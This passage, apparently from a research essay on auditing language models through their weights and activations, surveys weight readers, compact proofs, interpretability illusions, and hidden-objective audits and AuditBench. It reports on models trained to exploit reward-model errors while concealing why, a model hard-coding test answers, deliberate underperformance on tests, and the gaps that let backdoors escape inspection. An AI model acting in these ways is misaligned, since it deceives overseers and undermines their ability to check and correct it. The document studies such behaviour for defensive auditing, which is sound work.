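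Every copy in the topic test had a hidden topic, so the adapter was given no training examples where the right answer was "nothing". Before trusting an answer about a real update, an auditor should apply the adapter to the original model and to some harmless fine-tuned versions, and check whether it reports hidden topics there too.

Despite its name, DIT also isn't weight-only, because its answer comes from running the model with an adapter. The adapter changes how the model runs but never receives $\Delta W_i$ as an input. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it responds mainly to weights or to activations.

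Other researchers have trained networks that take weights as input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, reasons that if the weights and architecture determine everything a network does, another network might learn to map weights directly to an interpretation. So far the outputs have mostly been simpler than an interpretation. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites predictors of a network's test accuracy and training settings, and *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) cites a 2024 study that applied linear classifiers to weights in backdoor-detection competitions. An auditor can easily score such a predictor on networks with known answers, but can't learn what a backdoor does from a verdict that one exists.

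### Giving a general model the numbers

A third approach uses a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave Astra the weights of small networks trained to play video games, and it identified the game each one played. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the games were Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway.

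Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the prompt labelled each input channel, for example as obstacles or moving objects, and that the first layer's weights correspond directly to squares on the game's grid. This made the task easier than it sounds, because a reader could see which objects and positions mattered without following the computation past the first layer.

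*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) supports this view. In the replication, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game with almost perfect accuracy, which fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The answers therefore depended on the weights, but the study attributes them mostly to the layout of the input layer. It calls auditing from weights alone "possible but shallow".

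Takehi's team also tried a task closer to a real audit. They asked Astra which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter its users or agree with them. According to Ahmed, Astra couldn't identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone, but it could when the researchers also let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which are activations.

### Checking what the reader claims

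An AI model can produce a fluent explanation of any set of numbers, so Ahmed tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 was reading the weights of image classifiers or recognising familiar classifiers. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. Claude received all the weights as text, without tools or any way to run the network.

Some of its reasoning was sound. These networks keep a running average of each channel's variance, which starts at 1, and every training step keeps 90% of the old value. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left. Claude found values near 0.729 and correctly inferred about three steps of training. It did much worse when it had to say what the networks' outputs meant:

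| Network | What a good reader should do | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of animal and vehicle photos | Identify the images | Named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence |
| The same, with the outputs in a new order | Move the class names to the new positions | Found the four vehicle outputs, but gave them the names of the animals that usually occupy those positions |
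| The same, with the values in each array shuffled | Notice that the structure is gone | Still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence |
| Trained on satellite photos, 99.57% accurate | Describe land seen from above, or admit doubt | Described animal photos with 70% confidence and called the output for trees "frog" |

Reordering the outputs is the most revealing test because it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged and affects only a reader who relies on the usual order. Claude had found a real pattern in the weights but interpreted it from memory. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed didn't test Astra, so they are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

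Auditors of language models could make similar changes that leave the model's outputs intact, such as reordering the heads in a layer or rotating the residual stream. After a reordering, the AI model reading the weights should identify the same induction head at its new position. An auditor should also recompute every number in the explanation. In one of Ahmed's sessions, Claude quoted real weights but assigned them to channels two places away from the correct ones.

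A stricter check is to turn the explanation into a program and compare its outputs with the network's. In the replication study, two AI models separately translated a Breakout network into Python, and the programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were independent random samples, the true rate of disagreement would very probably be below 1 in 16,000. But Astra had written that network's weights, and the study describes such networks as behaving like compiled programs, so a network trained by gradient descent may be harder to translate.

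It also matters whether the AI model reading the weights has run the network. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) built a set of 42 tasks that limits such runs. A singular value decomposition can take more computation than running the network, so they couldn't simply cap computation. Instead, their software follows each calculation and flags any chain in which a weight matrix acts on activations, followed by a nonlinear function and then another weight matrix. Of the 29 ways of cheating they tried, the audit flagged 28 and the sandbox blocked the other.

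Ten of the tasks involve only reading weights, including finding induction heads in transformers without their embeddings and using the weight difference to work out what fine-tuning taught a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. The averages cover both small game networks and language models, so they don't show how reliably either AI model finds a head. Each AI model attempted each task only once or twice.

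### What the Qwen edit shows

The MIT team's most widely reported result was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra could work with the model's weights in a Python environment and study the model's answers to practice maths problems. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

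| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 score | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K score (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval score (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

The edit removed a fault without teaching the model any new maths. Before it, only about 7% of the MATH-500 answers finished within the limit, so the score could hardly have been much higher than that. Afterwards 67% finished, and this rise of 60 percentage points is enough to explain the whole 40-point gain in correct answers. Takehi's team then tried to improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped, but it barely improved. Its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

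The result shows that changing these weights can stop most of the looping, and that Qwen already had mathematical ability that the looping hid. But the fault may not have been in layers 15 and 19. As with ROME's edits to facts, a change to one layer might compensate for a problem in another.

Astra's success also doesn't prove that it understood the fault. According to Инк, the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, and Astra tested its hypotheses on maths problems during it. Someone who tries enough edits and keeps the best can improve a score with a poor explanation or none. Gradient descent routinely improves scores without an explanation. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that edits written by AI models can do as well as fine-tuning, but equal performance isn't evidence of deeper understanding. Fazl Barez,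 an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people had done similar work. That would make the method less novel, but its diagnosis could still be correct.

The *WeightBench* results suggest that such repairs are not yet routine. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 on 13 repair tasks, and when the model to be repaired was a language model, no AI model's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. Opus scored above zero on three of the four tasks that involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Marasini and colleagues also tested whether AI models could tell if a missing ability was blocked, as in Qwen, or had never been there. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. An AI model that can't make this distinction may spend hours on an edit that cannot work, and it would be a poor judge of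 whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed.

According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, Takehi's team published the full logs, including prompts, code, test results and edited networks. An auditor can therefore count the edits Astra tried and see whether its explanation came before or after the successful edit. Two further experiments would distinguish whether Astra understood the network or found the edit by search. One would give a simple search program the same number of trials, with random edits of the same size to the same two layers. The other would ask Astra to predict, without running Qwen again, which new prompts will still cause loops after the edit and what reversing the edit's sign will do.

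## Predicting what a model will do from its components

Suppose an auditor finds a head in a coding model that raises the logit of an insecure function call whenever it attends to a certain phrase. The finding holds up after checks for self-repair, and the head passes all four of Quirke's tests. The developer asks whether the model will write insecure code for its customers. The auditor can't answer from this head alone, because that also depends on when the head attends to the phrase, what the rest of the model adds and what the customers type.

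### Presence and absence

An auditor can prove that the model is able to write insecure code by finding one prompt that makes it do so, and knowing about the head helps the auditor choose which prompts to try. Proving that the model never writes insecure code requires covering every possible prompt.

Suppose the model writes the insecure call on prompt $x$ only if a margin $m(x)$ is above zero. The auditor can split the margin into a part that the known mechanisms explain and a remainder:

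$$m(x) = e(x) + r(x)$$

If the explained part is always −3, the model is safe as long as the remainder never exceeds 3. An average remainder of 0.1 on test prompts doesn't show this, because the remainder could be 5 on a prompt that contains a trigger. The auditor therefore needs an account of the whole model, which can leave some components unlabelled if it bounds their combined effect.

Claims about how often something happens are easier to support. If 3,000 randomly chosen customer prompts produce no insecure code, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. This estimate requires no knowledge of the attention heads, but it holds only while customers keep sending the same kinds of prompts.

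### Proofs from a reverse-engineered transformer

The best evidence that understanding a mechanism can support a guarantee comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with one attention head, a width of 32, and no MLP or layer normalisation, which works out to 8,320 weights. On average, the models got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

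The head's QK matrix gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. Each increase of 1 raises the attention score by about 1.24, so the head attends to 41 about 3.4 times as much as to 40. The OV matrix then copies whatever the head attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

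Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights, and proved that each program gives a valid minimum for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic it takes.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
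| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a head's output being a weighted average of what it reads. A mix of different small numbers therefore can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. So if the model is right on every sequence made from 40, a final 23 and either 5 or 12, it must also be right on (5, 40, 12, 23). This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about four million.

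The third proof takes even less arithmetic because it doesn't calculate every combination of numbers. Wherever it skips a calculation, it has to assume the worst case, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a logit is 10 when a certain number is large and 0 when it is small, while another part is −10 and 0 in the same two cases. The two parts always add up to zero, but a proof that takes the worst value of each separately would get 0 − 10 = −10, as if the number could be small and large at once. Gross and colleagues largely avoided this by moving the average of one part into the other before finding the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

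Some of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. This explanation is nearly true of all the models, and the guarantees were tighter for the models in which it was closest to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade causal explanations that researchers have obtained by any other method.

Even these guarantees don't show that a model never fails. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the models made about 13,000 on average. If someone had planted a wrong answer to one particular sequence, the guarantee would hardly have changed. The method can bound other measures of performance, such as the share of prompts that produce no insecure code, but only a guarantee of 100% would rule out insecure code.

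### Why the errors accumulate

The attention table in these models is a product of the embedding, query and key matrices. Replacing the table with its largest rank-one piece causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each matrix with a rank-one piece before multiplying. They didn't know how the small errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. This overstated the error by orders of magnitude and made the resulting guarantee worthless.

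This is worse in a larger model. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 components each leave an unexplained contribution of 0.1, which may be positive or negative, and that the model's answer is safe as long as the total stays below 3. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 1. If the signs are all the same, it will be 10. An auditor who can't explain why the signs don't all match has to assume a total of 10, which is over the limit.

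Later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones. If each of 32 layers could multiply an error by up to 1.5, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 430. Testing every input instead is impractical, since GPT-2 has about 6 × 10⁶⁵ possible 14-token prompts.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. They also couldn't find a short proof for the OV matrix, even though they knew it copies numbers, and had to multiply it out in full. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates might be good enough for predicting average accuracy, but they would be much less useful for ruling out a backdoor, because a trigger is designed to be an unusual input.

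### Explanations that fail on new data

Most explanations of language models come without proof. A researcher might instead simplify a head, check that the simplified model gives the same answers as the original on sample data, and then study the simplified model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two models still agree on unfamiliar data.

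Friedman and colleagues' first models had two layers with one head each and learned to close brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. To simplify this head, they applied singular value decomposition to its keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions with the largest singular values. This method analyses activations, so the result depends on the sequences used.

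The simplified model with only four directions made the same predictions as the full model nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. The full model also handled some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep where a version with eight directions did poorly. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the full model could do.

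Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction, in which the head gives all its attention to the highest-scoring token. This version matched the full model on new arrangements of brackets but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an auditor relying on it would have expected the full model to make fewer mistakes there than it did. A broader sample of data would not have corrected the error, because this simplification doesn't depend on any sample.

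Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads matched the full model less well on the new languages. The gap was particularly large for a head that seems to be an induction head. When this head kept only 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified and full models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in one of the new languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

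One likely reason for these failures is that the largest directions represent what varies most in the sample. A weaker direction may matter only in unusual situations, so removing it does no harm until one arises. Many behaviours that concern an auditor occur only in such situations.

These models were small, and the experiments simplified only one part at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gaps. At a minimum, auditors should test an explanation on kinds of text they didn't use to develop it, and write down their predictions before running the model.

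### Hidden-objective audits

Another way to test auditing methods is to give auditors a model with a known problem and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 systematic errors in their scoring, including the preference for chocolate in recipes that Kocher and colleagues later found signs of in a Llama model. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and for concealing why it did so.

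The model also began to exploit the other five errors, which this further training had never rewarded. Its objective was therefore broader than the 47 habits and covered anything it had learned that reward models score highly. An auditor who identified this objective could predict behaviour missing from a list of the trained habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, they had to identify the cause of one odd behaviour and more than 90% of the errors that the model exploited. The time in the table is the total researcher-hours each team spent before discovering that the model had learned about the errors.

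| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled replies | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

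A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activations with a few features from a large dictionary, much as a crosscoder does for two models. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the training texts that activate it most. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features the sentence activated. One was also active on the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining sample.

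Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1 could have made its discovery without looking inside the model.

The autoencoder did have an advantage when the input was a reply that contained chocolate for no good reason, rather than a description of that habit. It then led to the documents, which semantic search generally failed to find. Relevant features were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. Marks and colleagues conclude that looking inside a model can help with such audits in principle, but that their exercise doesn't establish how much it helps in practice.

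Team 3 had the model's weights but used only the text it produced. The team wrote the beginning of the model's reply as a private note about what to avoid mentioning, and let the model continue. In a later test of one such opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or training from human feedback. The team could search the data for those terms. It also found one of the documents through a fictional name that recurred in the data, much as the name Dr Elena Rodriguez recurred in the false-fact models.

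All three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and the crucial step for each was finding the invented documents in that data. None of them succeeded by identifying an attention head or reading the weight matrices. The weights helped two teams, who used them to record activations and build autoencoders. Marks and colleagues briefly tried a method for comparing the model at different stages of training and found it ineffective, but they caution that they didn't study it in enough detail to be confident.

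Team 4 might have succeeded through conversation, because the model would list all 52 errors if asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that described them. The team never thought to ask. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the hours they spent are weak evidence about their methods. The task was unusually suited to searching the data because some documents stated the model's secret outright. A disposition that arises from many unrelated examples might leave nothing so obvious to find.

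Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model and its training data, so other researchers can try the exercise.

### A benchmark with 56 models

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

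| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies with prefilled openings | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from text. Five others use the model's activations. These include sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and a separate model that describes activations in words. None of the five examines individual heads or compares weights, so the benchmark doesn't test the methods that deal most directly with heads.

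The tools' success depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received weaker concealment training. The five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on these models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger concealment training. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training. No tool of any kind raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

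Even so, tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped a lot. On one of the easier models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs when it could only converse with the model. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in eight, because features about AI policy gave it a topic to ask about. With either of two text tools, it succeeded in 15. No activation tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, but simulated user messages did, because some of the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic.

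The agent didn't always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty was misleading because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, so these results depend on the agent as well as the tools.

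*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier work on such agents, raises the question of how an auditor can know that an audit has caught everything. Results on AuditBench can't settle this, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Its success rates don't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, or how confident one should be when an agent finds nothing. In another exercise, which included harmless models, auditors received five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

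Developers also describe their own audits in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. If a system card mentions an internal inspection, readers should check whether the developer would have reached the same conclusion without it, as Marks and colleagues checked Team 1's discovery against a semantic search.

### False alarms among thousands of heads

An auditor who scans every head for signs of a behaviour will get false alarms. Suppose a model has 4,096 heads, five of which contribute to a harmful behaviour, and a test flags 80% of the heads that contribute and 1% of those that don't.

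| | Heads | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to the behaviour | 5 | 4 |
| Do not contribute | 4,091 | About 41 |
| Total | 4,096 | About 45 |

Only about 9% of the flagged heads contribute to the behaviour, even though the test seems accurate. The total number of flagged heads isn't informative either, because a harmless model would have about 41, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by six. An auditor who counted 45 would have no reason to suspect this model more than a harmless one.

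A second test of the flagged heads would help considerably. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 3.2 relevant heads and 0.4 irrelevant ones would remain, so most of the remaining flags would be correct. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because if both tests use the same prompts, peculiarities in those prompts may cause the same errors in both.

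But the second test also makes the auditor more likely to miss a head that matters. If the test detects each of the five heads independently, the chance of flagging all five is about 33% after one round and 11% after two. Requiring more evidence for each head makes the auditor's list more reliable but less complete. This strengthens claims that a mechanism is present and weakens any claim that the model contains no others.

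### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

Even if an auditor labelled every component correctly, they might not know what the components do together. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this concern about Nick Cammarata's work on legible neurons. The Hindustan Times gave the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks.

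Suppose a model takes a harmful action only when a certain total exceeds 1, and two neurons, correctly labeled "pointed objects" and "socks", each add 0.6. Neither neuron triggers the action alone, but together they do, and neither label sounds dangerous. The example is deliberately absurd, but the same could happen with two attention heads. As with backup heads, checking every pair is impractical, since the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs.

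Cammarata's essay offers a reply to this example, though he wasn't answering it. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he compares a network to a jigsaw or crossword, in which each solved part narrows the possibilities for the rest. He argues that understanding therefore compounds as researchers map more of the network, and that understanding a whole network may even be easier than picking out a single concept such as deception. He calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

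The reply has some force, because an auditor with a good map wouldn't have to check every pair. They could work backwards from the harmful action to whatever computes the total, then see which neurons feed into it, which would make the connection between pointed objects and socks easy to see.

However, this works only if researchers understand every component the behaviour depends on. Suppose they understood 97% of a model's neurons, and a harmful behaviour depended on ten neurons chosen at random. The chance that they understood all ten would be about 74%. It could be much lower if the neurons involved in rare behaviours are the hardest to understand.

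Cammarata's argument is a reason to expect progress towards a complete map, but it doesn't show that a nearly complete map would justify a guarantee. Gross and colleagues' results suggest that such a map might not, because small unexplained parts ruined some of their guarantees. In principle, someone could also plant a behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

### Prompts, tools and memory

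A model's weights determine how it responds to each input, so predicting its behavior also requires knowing which inputs it will receive. This matters most for agents, which let a model act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. The model's input then includes the developer's instructions, the results of its earlier actions and any notes it has saved in memory. The same model could therefore behave well in one agent and badly in another.

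Marks and colleagues showed that a single document in the prompt can change what a model does. They gave their model several news articles, one of which described a new error in reward models, a preference for unnecessary code blocks. They then asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block, although it had first learned of this error from the prompt. A complete list of the habits the model acquired in training would not have included this one. Knowing the model's objective would have helped an auditor predict the behavior, but the auditor would also have needed to know that the article was in the prompt.

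Tools affect a model's inputs and also the consequences of its outputs. An agent with access to a computer may run a dangerous command that it writes, whereas a model without tools depends on a person to run it. To predict what an agent will do, an auditor has to specify its instructions, tools and memory along with its weights, and revise the prediction when any of them changes.
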